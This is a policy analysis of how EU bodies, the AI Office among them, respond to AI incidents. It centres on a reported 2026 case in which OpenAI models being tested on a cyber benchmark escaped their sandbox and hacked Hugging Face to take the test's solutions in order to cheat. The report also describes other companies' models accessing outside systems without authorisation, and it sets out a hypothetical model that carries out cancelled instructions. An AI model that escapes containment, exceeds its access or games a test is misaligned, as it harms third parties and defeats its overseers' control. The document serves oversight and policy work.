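In July 2026, AI agents attacked a computer network, the kind of AI failure that the Union's cyber authorities are best equipped to handle. But the response the Commission has made public consists mainly of questions from the AI Office to AI companies. In November the Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' escapes had affected the Union, something crisis managers would want to know on the first day.

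### How the models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. Willison (2026) describes one such test, ExploitGym, in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The test has 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet.

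The models escaped by exploiting a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, broke into its systems and took the solutions. Nobody had told them to attack another company. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was looking for information it could use to cheat.

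Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face suspected an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model was behind it until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, and the two companies investigated together.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI found that the agents had used exposed credentials belonging to other organisations in the attack, so those organisations, like Hugging Face, had reason to investigate.

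Before the incident, in May, agents had begun using internal software to communicate with each other in ways OpenAI had not expected, and in early July they compromised that software and caused an outage. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on unreleased models, OpenAI's staff noticed the unusual messages in May but let the training continue. The AI Act would probably not have required a report on either event, because the damage stayed inside OpenAI.

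### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach in July. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it had to report within five days of learning that its models were involved. If OpenAI realised this only when Hugging Face went public on 16 July, its report was due by 21 July, the day of its own announcement. If its engineers knew earlier, the deadline was earlier. To judge whether the report was on time, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement and when it notified the AI Office.

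OpenAI did not report every incident. In May, its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed this on 11 September and described attempts to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm those attempts, and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

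In another case, OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into a message board. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this to the Commission. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that it did, and that a spokesperson confirmed this on 7 September. Euractiv writes that it did not. Euractiv is more likely to be right, since it was in direct contact with the Commission and published ten days later. The report the Commission was examining in early September may well have been the one about Hugging Face.

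Other companies had similar incidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed credentials that it took to be part of the test.

### From routine questions to questions about incidents

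The Commission's enforcement powers over AI models took effect on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Commission has since sent routine requests for information and requests about particular incidents. News reports do not always distinguish between the two.

| Requests | Recipients | Main subjects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent on 24 August | More than 30 providers of general-purpose models | Security, external evaluation, monitoring of models in use | Routine supervision |
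| Reported on 14 October; date of sending unclear | OpenAI and Anthropic | How they contain and test their models | Follow-up to incidents |
| Reported in November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the Union, changes in safety practices | Follow-up to incidents |

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests on 29 August, which is why some reports give that date. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so the summer's events may have influenced the questions. But a company could have answered them without explaining what had gone wrong at Hugging Face.

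In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Such a request comes well before any fine, and the Commission can send one without suspecting a particular breach of the Act.

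In November, the AI Office asked the two companies more specific questions, covering every time a model had breached containment, whether the Union was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Scientific Panel had contributed questions after meeting Virkkunen on 9 October. The Commission also wanted to know more about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk adds.

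Asking about every instance was sensible, because it was outside researchers who revealed the RubyGems incident. But the question about effects in the Union came late. The panel met on 23 November, four months after OpenAI's announcement. A supervisor can still use that information months later to decide whether a company's safety practices are adequate, but a hospital whose credentials an agent had stolen would need to change them the same day.

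According to Uuk, an open letter from several civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers says that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents this year. The companies' answers could show how many such incidents occurred and in which countries.

National governments also discussed the incidents at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, as part of a wider review of developments in AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The meeting summary does not mention any decision about a joint response.

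### The dispute over models in testing

OpenAI's research model was not on the market when it broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model.

Huxiu uses three of the Act's definitions to argue that a company that tests a model only in its own laboratory does not have to assess the model's risks, protect the model or report incidents involving it. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time for distribution or use.

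Article 2(8) of the Act supports the same conclusion, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing once the agents were inside another company's systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

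The Commission takes a much wider view, and told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This is reasonable for a model that later goes on sale, since a company makes many of its most important safety decisions before release. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but some safeguards were off during the test. Excluding testing from the Act would therefore leave out the stage at which a model may be least restrained.

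The Commission's view is harder to defend for a model that its developer never intends to sell. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Recital 97 offers some support for this, because it exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps engineers build the next commercial model might well be essential to a product. Andrš also points out that AI companies already rely heavily on AI in their own research, so the question will come up more often.

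The Commission can ask about the Hugging Face breach more easily because it involved two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the Commission could base its questions on that model without settling the status of the other, a research model. OpenAI could reply that the research model did most of the damage and that the Commission may ask only about GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part. That argument would be risky because OpenAI has promised to be more open about such incidents.

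Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. The narrow reading is closer to the Act's wording, while the wide one does more to protect people from dangerous models. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide, but only if a company challenges a Commission decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far given the Commission documents voluntarily, so a ruling could be years away.

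Even if the Commission won that argument, it could not easily prevent another escape, because its power to take a model off the European market has little effect on one that runs only in an American laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers could also claim to have shut down the model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safety measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

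### Whether OpenAI owed a report

Even if the AI Act covers the models, Article 55 requires reports only of serious incidents. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue in the online journal Lawfare that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The breach does not clearly match any of the four harms in the Act's definition. No deaths or injuries are known, and a platform for sharing AI models is not clearly critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. Hugging Face had to investigate and secure its systems, but it is debatable whether that amounts to serious harm to property. If the stolen datasets contained personal data, the breach might have infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. However, OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which committed it to reporting cyberattacks like this one whether or not the Act required it.

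A future escape could more easily fall outside the Act. Suppose an internal research model enters a Spanish hospital's network, reads technical files and leaves without disrupting anything. No model on the market would be involved, and it would be hard to show that any of the four harms had occurred. The hospital's security staff would still want to know how the model got in, and other hospitals with the same software might be at risk.

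Hennis finds that the case of the German-language website probably does not meet the definition either. The agents had filled a dormant site with messages, but nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Hennis seems to be wrong that OpenAI reported this case, but that does not affect the legal analysis. He notes that the Code covers near misses as well as serious incidents. If either suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, signatories must reassess their whole safety framework. A company might therefore have to change its safety practices because of an event it did not have to report as a serious incident.

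Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report rather narrowly, since it reported only the most serious of its known incidents. The Act leaves room for this because it sets no clear threshold of severity. In September, the Commission's digital spokesperson warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". This may encourage companies to report more, but it does not clarify which events to include.

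### The crisis networks and the French authorities

The Commission's November notices mention the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and the AI Board, but not the CSIRTs network, EU-CyCLONe or any French authority. This is weak evidence about whether those bodies were involved, because the notices are about the AI Act and CSIRTs normally keep companies' reports confidential. The public record is clearer for the IPCR, because the Council lists its activations, and the breach is not among them.

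Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, so France would be an obvious place for it to seek help. Its reporting duties are less certain. If NIS2 covers the company as a cloud provider, it had to warn a national CSIRT of any significant incident, though not necessarily the French one.

The breach was clearly a cybersecurity incident, because the agents gained access to confidential data. It is much less likely to have been a large-scale one, since the known damage was limited to some internal datasets and credentials at one company. The damage could have been far worse if the agents had tampered with the models that developers download from Hugging Face, because those models end up in products in many countries.

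The CSIRTs network could have been useful even below that threshold. OpenAI knew how its agents had attacked, and Hugging Face knew what traces they had left. National CSIRTs could have used this information to look for the same activity elsewhere. This would have been especially useful between 16 and 21 July, when Hugging Face had made the intrusion public but OpenAI had not yet acknowledged its role.

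Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may make cyber authorities more likely to hear about such an attack in future. OpenAI told the maker of the software about the flaw that let the models out of the sandbox, but the Act's duty to report exploited flaws was not due to start until 11 September 2026, about two months too late for this case. The Act defines these as flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited. A software maker could argue that a model trying to pass a test is not malicious, although the risk to the maker's other customers would be the same.

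The authorities could also get information from the police. Huxiu points out that the agents' actions would have been a series of crimes if a person had committed them. But Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly seek to hold it responsible. That probably helped both companies respond faster, but it may also have left fewer official records for other organisations to learn from.

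Virkkunen warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### The comparison with Mythos

The Union had faced a different problem in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release. The model's capabilities caused concern, although there was no harm to report. According to Willison, it solved 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 came second with 120, and most of the other models solved fewer than 15.

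A dangerous ability is not a serious incident, so Mythos did not trigger a report under Article 55(1)(c). For such abilities, the Act provides for a risk assessment by the provider, an alert from the Scientific Panel and an evaluation by the AI Office. In spring the Office could not yet use its enforcement powers, and the panel's experts were not appointed until June. The Commission therefore had to rely largely on what Anthropic chose to tell it. It addressed the wider problem in July with its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence.

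Since August, the Commission has been able to respond to a similar model with a formal request or an evaluation before any attack occurs. But the dispute over testing would arise again. Supplying the model to even a few European customers could count as placing it on the market. If the developer kept it entirely in-house because it was too dangerous to sell, the AI Office might have no authority over it.

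## A worked example: one AI model fails in four countries

This case is hypothetical. On the evening of Monday 8 February 2027, an American company updates a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The updated model sometimes carries out instructions that people have cancelled. Two European software companies sell agents built on it. One company's agents operate switches for electricity distributors in Austria and Czechia. The other's send blood and medicines around hospitals in Denmark and Italy.

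From 08:00 on Tuesday, the electricity agents reconnect lines that engineers had switched off for repairs. This destroys a large transformer in Austria that will take more than a year to replace, and 300,000 people in the two countries lose power. The hospital agents send supplies to wards that no longer need them. That night a patient in Italy dies while waiting for blood. There is no sign of an attacker, and the American company's servers are running normally.

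Some of the assumptions make things easier for the authorities. The American company has signed the Code of Practice and cooperates. It released the model in 2026, so the AI Office's powers already apply. National law requires the distributors and hospitals to report under NIS2. The assumption that no country has failures in both sectors makes things harder, because no government can see the whole problem at home.

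### Legal deadlines and assumed speed

The second column of this table gives deadlines from the law or the Code. The third is a guess at how quickly people would work things out.

| Time since the start | Reports due | Assumed events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Tuesday 9 February, 08:00) | None | Distributors notice the wrong commands at once |
| 6 hours (Tuesday, 14:00) | None | Distributors have switched their agents off; hospitals are looking for missing supplies |
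| 24 hours (Wednesday, 08:00) | Distributors' early warnings under NIS2 | Hospitals realise that their agents are at fault; at 14:00 the American company learns of the blackout and its model's part in it |
| 48 hours (Thursday, 08:00) | Hospitals' early warnings under NIS2 | At 14:00 the American company learns of the hospital failures and the death; by 18:00 it has restored the old model |
| 72 hours (Friday, 08:00) | Distributors' full notifications under NIS2; by the end of the day, the American company's first report under the Code | The company reports on time |
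| 10 days (Friday 19 February) | None | Most customers have power again |
| 15 days (Wednesday 24 February) | None | The AI Office is studying the company's answers |

Nothing is due at 10 or 15 days, because the Code's deadlines of those lengths run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company learned of the death on Thursday 11 February, so a separate report on the death would be due by 21 February. A sensible company would include it in Friday's report.

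### The first day

At 14:00 on Tuesday, the distributors know that their agents sent the commands, but not why. Hospital staff in Denmark and Italy suspect the couriers. The American company knows when it released the update but does not know about any of the damage.

Austria could already ask the ERCC for generators. EU-CyCLONe could activate because two countries are affected, and Lithuania, which holds the Council Presidency, could activate the IPCR on grounds of political significance alone. But officials would probably wait to see whether the power came back that evening.

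The distributors do not need permission to switch off their agents. If one hesitated, the national cybersecurity authority could order it to do so under Article 32 of NIS2, which lets these authorities give essential entities binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident.

By Wednesday morning, the distributors must tell their CSIRTs whether they suspect a malicious act, and they might reasonably say yes. A distributor that cannot rule out an intruder would be unwise to rely on the argument that NIS2 does not apply because the agents had permission to operate the switches. The distributors may also have to report under the directive on critical entities. As the European Commission notes in its draft guidance, that directive requires notice within 24 hours of a significant disruption to an essential service. This duty applies whether or not the cause was digital, but the report may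 go to a different authority.

### The second and third days

The company that makes the electricity agents spends Tuesday looking for a mistake in its own code and contacts the American company on Wednesday afternoon. The maker of the hospital agents contacts it a day later, and the American company then sees that two unrelated products are ignoring cancellations. It restores the previous version that evening. This stops new errors but does not reverse commands the agents have already carried out, so engineers still have to check every line and nurses still have to find the missing blood.

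EU-CyCLONe would probably be active by Thursday morning. The Council of the European Union foresees joint meetings between the network and private companies, so the members could question the American company directly. Once they knew that a faulty update was the cause, some members might argue that the case was no longer a cybersecurity incident. Others could cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a precedent for treating it as one, because NÚKIB (2024), the Czech cybersecurity authority, analysed that faulty update in its monthly incident report although it was not an attack. But the CrowdStrike update crashed computers, which clearly affects availability, and the computers in this case are working.

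If the cyber networks withdrew, Austria and Czechia could still use the Critical Infrastructure Blueprint, provided the Lithuanian Presidency agreed that they needed a coordinated response. Denmark and Italy could join on the same terms, since the Blueprint also covers health.

On Friday the American company's report gives the AI Office its first full account of the model, the chain of events and the victims the company knows of. If the Office sends a binding request for more information that day, the period for replying starts on Monday 15 February. The Office has little reason to order anything, because the company has already restored the old model.

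Friday's deadline applies only if the blackout counts as irreversible. The American company might argue that it does not, since the power came back. Its first deadline would then be 21 February, for reporting the death, and it would have until 25 February to report the damaged transformer as serious harm to property. The AI Office might therefore hear nothing for 12 days. The draft guidance on Article 73 would support treating the loss of the transformer as irreversible, but it does not cover reports on models.

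### Ten and fifteen days

By 19 February the AI Office could have the company's answers, and it could start evaluating the model after consulting the AI Board. It could order interim measures if the company appeared to have broken the Act. Ministers would be more concerned with finding a spare transformer and deciding whether other countries should keep similar agents switched off.

The AI Office moved much more slowly in 2026. About 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Euronews reported that the Office had sent formal requests about the breach. This suggests that an evaluation within two weeks would be optimistic, though the case is a poor guide to an emergency because the Office had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days and the breach caused no blackouts.

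The next scheduled reports are due on 12 March, when the distributors must send their CSIRTs a final report and the American company must send the AI Office an update. Restoring the old model does not by itself end the company's duty to send the update. Under the Code's safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), an incident is "resolved" only when the provider has repaired the harm as far as possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks.

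### The same failure after December 2027

A year later, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would apply, but they might add little. The Act lists AI that serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it still includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can send power into a line under repair should qualify. Its maker would have to report the destroyed transformer to the Austrian and Czech market surveillance authorities within two days. Under Article 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that period can start when the distributors become aware of the incident, so the report could be due before the maker has finished checking its own code.

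The Danish and Italian AI authorities would probably receive no reports. The Act's high-risk list includes software that ranks emergency patients but does not appear to include software that moves blood between wards. Even the Austrian and Czech reports might not come, because the draft guidance makes an exception for electricity systems and the Act exempts designs already on the market.

### When one body could see the common cause

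The American company is the first to connect the failures, 54 hours after they began, although a public body could do so slightly earlier. By 08:00 on Thursday, at the 48-hour mark, the CSIRTs in all four countries should have received an early warning, and the CSIRTs network could compare them. But an early warning does not have to name the software involved or the AI model inside it. The network would find the connection only if, for example, a technician in Copenhagen mentioned the model and a colleague in Vienna recognised the name. Otherwise, the AI Office would probably be the first public body to learn of the connection, on Friday.

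The CrowdStrike outage was much easier to recognise. *Following July's CrowdStrike outage* (2024), an analysis by the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that about 8.5 million computers showed the same blue error screen. The failures in this example, such as a live power line in Austria and a missing bag of blood in Italy, look unrelated.

Officials also have to avoid linking unrelated failures. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) points out that Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage the day before the CrowdStrike update. In the hypothetical case, the software companies could check whether the failures share a cause by running both kinds of agent on the old model. If both stopped ignoring cancellations, the model update would almost certainly be the cause.

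Three changes would bring the moment forward:

- If the early warnings had to name the AI model, the CSIRTs network would not need luck to make the connection at 48 hours.
- If the American company tracked how often its model acted on cancelled instructions, it could notice a jump within hours of the update. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the Union to have a strategy for monitoring AI agents in real time, which could include data of this kind.
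- If the maker of the electricity agents had called the American company on Tuesday afternoon, the company could have warned all its business customers that evening.

The third would probably help most in this case, and it needs no new law. A short warning that agents might be acting on cancelled instructions could have led the Italian hospital to check its blood deliveries before the patient died.

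### Who could switch the agents off

| Who | What they can stop | Soonest | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor or hospital (deployer) | Its own agents | Minutes | Has to suspect the agents, and needs staff who can do the work |
| Software company | All the agents it has sold, if it runs them centrally | Minutes | Cannot stop the other company's agents |
| American company (model provider) | The update, or the whole model | Minutes after it decides | Withdrawing the whole model would stop many healthy products |
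| National cybersecurity authority | Agents at essential entities in its country, through binding instructions | Hours | Has to treat the case as a matter for NIS2 |
| National AI authority | Agents on its national market | Days | Has few rules to enforce before December 2027 |
| AI Office | The model on the EU market, through an order to the provider | Days | Cannot operate the American servers itself |

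Deployers are best placed to act, but only once they know what is wrong. The distributors stopped their agents within six hours, but the hospitals left theirs running for a day because they blamed the couriers. The American company could have protected both by restoring the old model on Tuesday, and would have if anyone had told it about the blackout.

If the American company refused to restore the old version, the national authorities would be more likely to help than the AI Office. The AI Office can threaten a fine, but the Danish and Italian governments could tell their public hospitals that same afternoon to stop using the agents.

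The division of work would change if the American company had built the agents itself. Under amendments the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted in 2026, the AI Office would be responsible for the hospital agents, unless they were medical devices. The Austrian and Czech authorities would be responsible for the electricity agents. When the Office requested information about the hospital agents, it would have to send a copy of the request to the authority in the country where the American company has its legal representative, which might be Ireland, even though nothing has failed there. The Office would work with the Italian authority to access the data of a public hospital in Italy.

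### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows what happens to the main routes when one fact of the case changes.

| Route | Agents attack networks | Model gives harmful medical advice | Dangerous capability, no harm yet | Weights openly published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to the AI Office | Open | Open | Closed | Open, but probably later |
| NIS2 reports | Open | Probably closed | Voluntary only | Open |
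| EU-CyCLONe activation | Open | Probably closed | Closed unless an attack seems likely | Open |
| IPCR | Open | Open | Monitoring page most likely | Open |
| UCPM | Open | Open, but of little use | Only if a disaster is imminent | Open |
| Provider stops the model | Only if the agents use its servers | Open | Open | Closed |

#### The agents are attacking networks deliberately

Suppose the agents are breaking into the distributors' and hospitals' networks, perhaps because criminals told them to or because it helps them finish a task, as in the Hugging Face breach. This would clearly be a cybersecurity incident. EU-CyCLONe would stay involved past the third day, governments could call on the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, and the police would have a crime to investigate.

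The CSIRTs would probably see the common cause sooner too, because they routinely compare the traces intruders leave. Two of them might find the same internet addresses on the first day. Identifying the model behind the attack would be harder than in the main case, because the hospitals did not buy these agents and so have no supplier to call.

They also have no direct way to shut down the agents. They can disconnect their own networks, which may hurt patients, or wait for somebody else to stop the agents. If the agents run on the American company's servers, the company can block the accounts they use, but it first has to distinguish those accounts from its other customers' accounts. The traces held by the CSIRTs would help it do this, so the most useful handover in this version is from the cyber authorities to the AI company.

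Herbosch's doubts about whether companies must report such attacks would hardly matter here, because a patient has died and a transformer has been destroyed.

#### The model gives harmful medical advice

Suppose instead that the updated model recommends double the safe dose of a common heart medicine, both to patients using chatbots and to doctors using hospital assistants, while every computer works normally. This is not a cybersecurity incident on the narrow reading of NIS2, and probably not on the broad one. No early warnings would then be due, and the two cyber networks and the Reserve would have no incident to respond to.

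The American company must still report deaths and serious harm to health, but it may dispute the cause by arguing that a doctor who follows bad advice has also made a mistake. The draft guidance on high-risk systems covers a case in which a wrong analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, but it excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. The company's argument looks weak because doctors can be expected to trust a confident answer about a dose.

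The common cause might take weeks to emerge. Each hospital would see only a few overdoses, among patients who were already ill, and doctors may not ask whether a patient consulted a chatbot. Poison centres and medicines regulators would probably notice before any AI authority. Health ministries could then alert each other through the Union's Early Warning and Response System, which covers serious health threats of unknown origin, as this one would be until someone suspected the model.

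The AI Office would have more power than in the main case. If the American company runs the chatbot itself, and the chatbot is not a medical device, the Office supervises both the chatbot and the model and can order the company to correct the chatbot. But it can do so only if the company has breached the Act, and few of the Act's rules for ordinary chatbots concern the accuracy of their answers. A public warning from the four health ministries would be faster.

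#### Nobody has been harmed yet

In this version, the American company's testers find that the updated model can work out how to disable the equipment that protects European substations. No agent has tried to do so. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, would call this an AI hazard, its term for an event in which the development or use of AI could be harmful. The AI Act does not require hazards as such to be reported.

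It may not even be a near miss, which the Code defines as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". An agent that tried and failed to open a switch would clearly fit that definition, but it is less clear that a test result would. The company would probably have to update its Model Report, which could take weeks. The Scientific Panel could also send the AI Office an alert if its experts heard about the finding.

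The tools that are too slow for a blackout are useful here because the Office has time to evaluate the model, discuss safeguards with the company and, if the evaluation raises serious concern, ask for mitigation measures. If the company has never released the model, it could dispute whether the Office has any authority over it.

The electricity distributors are the most likely to lose out. They could protect their substations if they knew what the model had found, but the AI Act does not require the company or the Office to tell them. The Cyber Blueprint does encourage CSIRTs to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities before an incident, so a call to one CSIRT could be enough to reach the others. The caller would have to be careful, because a detailed warning would also help attackers.

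#### Anyone can download the model

Suppose finally that the American company published the model's weights and that the two software companies run their own copies. The American company could not restore the old version on other people's computers. An order from the AI Office to withdraw the model would do little beyond stopping new downloads from the company's own website. The software companies, distributors and hospitals would have to replace or switch off each copy.

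Article 55 also applies to open models with systemic risk, so the company still has to report. But it can't see what users ask its model to do and may learn of the blackout from the news, so its first report could come much later than Friday. Neither the company nor the AI Office would have a complete list of users, so authorities would have to warn the general public. The Blueprint suggests involving the IPCR's informal network of crisis communicators, which could help the four governments give the same advice.

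Open weights also have advantages in this case. Customers install updates when it suits them, so the failures would probably start on different days. If the Austrian distributor updated on Monday and the Italian hospital planned to update on Friday, a warning on Wednesday would prevent the death. Investigators could also start sooner. A CSIRT or a university could download both versions on Tuesday afternoon and test how each handles a cancelled instruction. In the main case, the AI Office would need a formal decision before it could demand the same access.

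## Proposals for connecting AI oversight and crisis response

In the four-country example, a call to the American company on Tuesday could have saved the patient in Italy. Several proposals would make an early warning more likely, for example by testing models before release, collecting incident reports in one place or monitoring AI agents while they work. None would require the AI Office to alert EU-CyCLONe or the ERCC, so whether they were alerted would still depend on individual officials.

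### The Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI

The Action Plan of July 2026 is mainly about cyberattacks that use AI. It would help Europeans learn earlier what new models can do and prepare for losing access to them, but it would help much less with model failures that do not involve an attack.

#### Testing models before release

Under the European Commission's plan for a European evaluation capacity, evaluators would measure what models can do, particularly in cyberattacks, and check whether providers' safeguards work. The Commission also plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code of Practice.

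In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society organisations point out that the strictest duties in the AI Act depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the Union to be able to verify these claims, including those about computing power and test results.

The plan does not specify who would receive the evaluators' early warnings. Providers could also keep using evaluators outside Europe, because the new capacity would only add a European option. Tests before release can miss faults that appear later. To catch the fault in the four-country example, the evaluators would have had to test Monday's update as well as the original model, and check how the update handled cancelled instructions.

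#### Access to models, and what to do if it ends

Some companies give their most capable cyber models only to selected organisations, and Europeans often do not know how the companies choose. The Commission is preparing guidance with ENISA called the European Blueprint for structured access. It would set criteria for which authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers should get access, and security conditions to prevent misuse. It would also encourage providers to tell Europeans early about planned access programmes. Earlier notice could have given national authorities more time to prepare for Claude Mythos Preview.

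The same document is meant to include the contingency measures for a loss of access, but the Commission has not yet said what they will be. They could include a list of substitute models and an agreement on which hospitals and power companies get help first. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with Member States.

The guidance's main weakness is that it will not create new obligations for providers. If the US government ordered a company to cut off foreign customers, the company would have to obey, whatever the Blueprint recommended. Europe would depend less on such decisions if it had leading models of its own, but the Commission estimates that developing them would take hundreds of billions of euros of investment.

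Restricting access may not limit the spread of dangerous abilities for long either. In a July note, ENISA (2026) expected models with openly published weights to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, or between April and July 2027. After that, attackers could run comparable models on their own computers.

#### What the plan asks of the crisis networks

The plan's second pillar, on preparing Europe's cybersecurity organisations for AI, calls for structured sharing of information about AI-driven threats "through relevant Union networks". These could include the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe, which the pillar never mentions, but neither network gets a specific task or deadline.

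The pillar does name the NIS Cooperation Group, in which national governments, the Commission and ENISA discuss cybersecurity policy. Under the pillar, Member States should use the group to assess how well critical infrastructure is prepared and, where appropriate, work with the AI Board. This would usefully bring cyber and AI officials together before an emergency, but neither body manages incidents.

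ENISA should also explore ways to help AI providers share threat intelligence. This could become the most useful part of the pillar for crisis managers. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI could have sent ENISA the traces its agents left, and ENISA could have passed them to every national CSIRT. The plan gives no date for such an arrangement.

Most of the other measures aim to find and fix weaknesses in software. Governments are encouraged to use spare capacity in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for this, and ENISA will try to match important open-source projects with sponsors who can help maintain them.

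#### Progress by December 2026

ENISA's July note gave national authorities, policymakers and companies a first set of recommendations, and the plan calls for more guidance starting in the third quarter of 2026. The AI Office updated the AI Act's advisory forum on the plan on 16 November.

The access Blueprint is due by the end of 2026, as is a platform where infrastructure operators and public authorities could test AI for cybersecurity work. As of early December, neither appears to be available. A hospital could use the platform to see how well a model finds weaknesses in its network, but the platform is not designed for testing agents that deliver blood.

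### A single entry point for incident reports

In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies report an incident under several laws through one platform, which ENISA would run. The proposal is part of the wider Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that has already amended the AI Act.

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws involved, including NIS2, the data protection regulation, the financial rules in DORA, the directive on critical entities and the Cyber Resilience Act. It does not list the AI Act, and Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included".

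DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) proposes adding the AI Act, using one template for all reports, and setting a common 72-hour deadline for the substantive report that starts only when a company has confirmed the incident. One template would be useful to crisis managers, especially if it had a field for the AI model involved. But the later starting point could be harmful in an emergency. The maker of the ambulance software might need a week to confirm that its product was misjudging strokes, and would then have another 72 hours to report it.

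#### What it would change

The proposal would reduce duplicate work for companies, but Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the existing thresholds, deadlines and recipients would stay in place. So even if legislators added the AI Act, an AI incident report would not automatically reach a CSIRT.

In the ambulance case, a shared form would not combine the software company's AI Act report with the ambulance services' NIS2 reports. ENISA could notice that they concerned the same software, but only if it had enough staff and the law allowed them to compare the reports. Legislators could solve this more directly by having the platform send the national CSIRT a copy of any AI report that mentions a hospital, power grid or emergency service.

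#### Where the proposal stands

Some officials in the Council of the EU favoured a much smaller change. A Council working paper suggested a public website, also run by ENISA, that would explain when, where and how to report and might redirect companies to the right authority. The website would be cheaper and would avoid gathering sensitive reports in one place, but it would not help authorities link related reports.

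On 21 October 2026, Member States agreed on their negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Member States will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission.

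Under the Commission's version, the platform would open at least 18 months after the law's approval, and the Commission could add six months if tests showed it was not ready, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*. If the law were approved on 1 April 2027, companies could start using the platform on 1 October 2028, or on 1 April 2029 with the extension.

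### Criteria for escalating an incident

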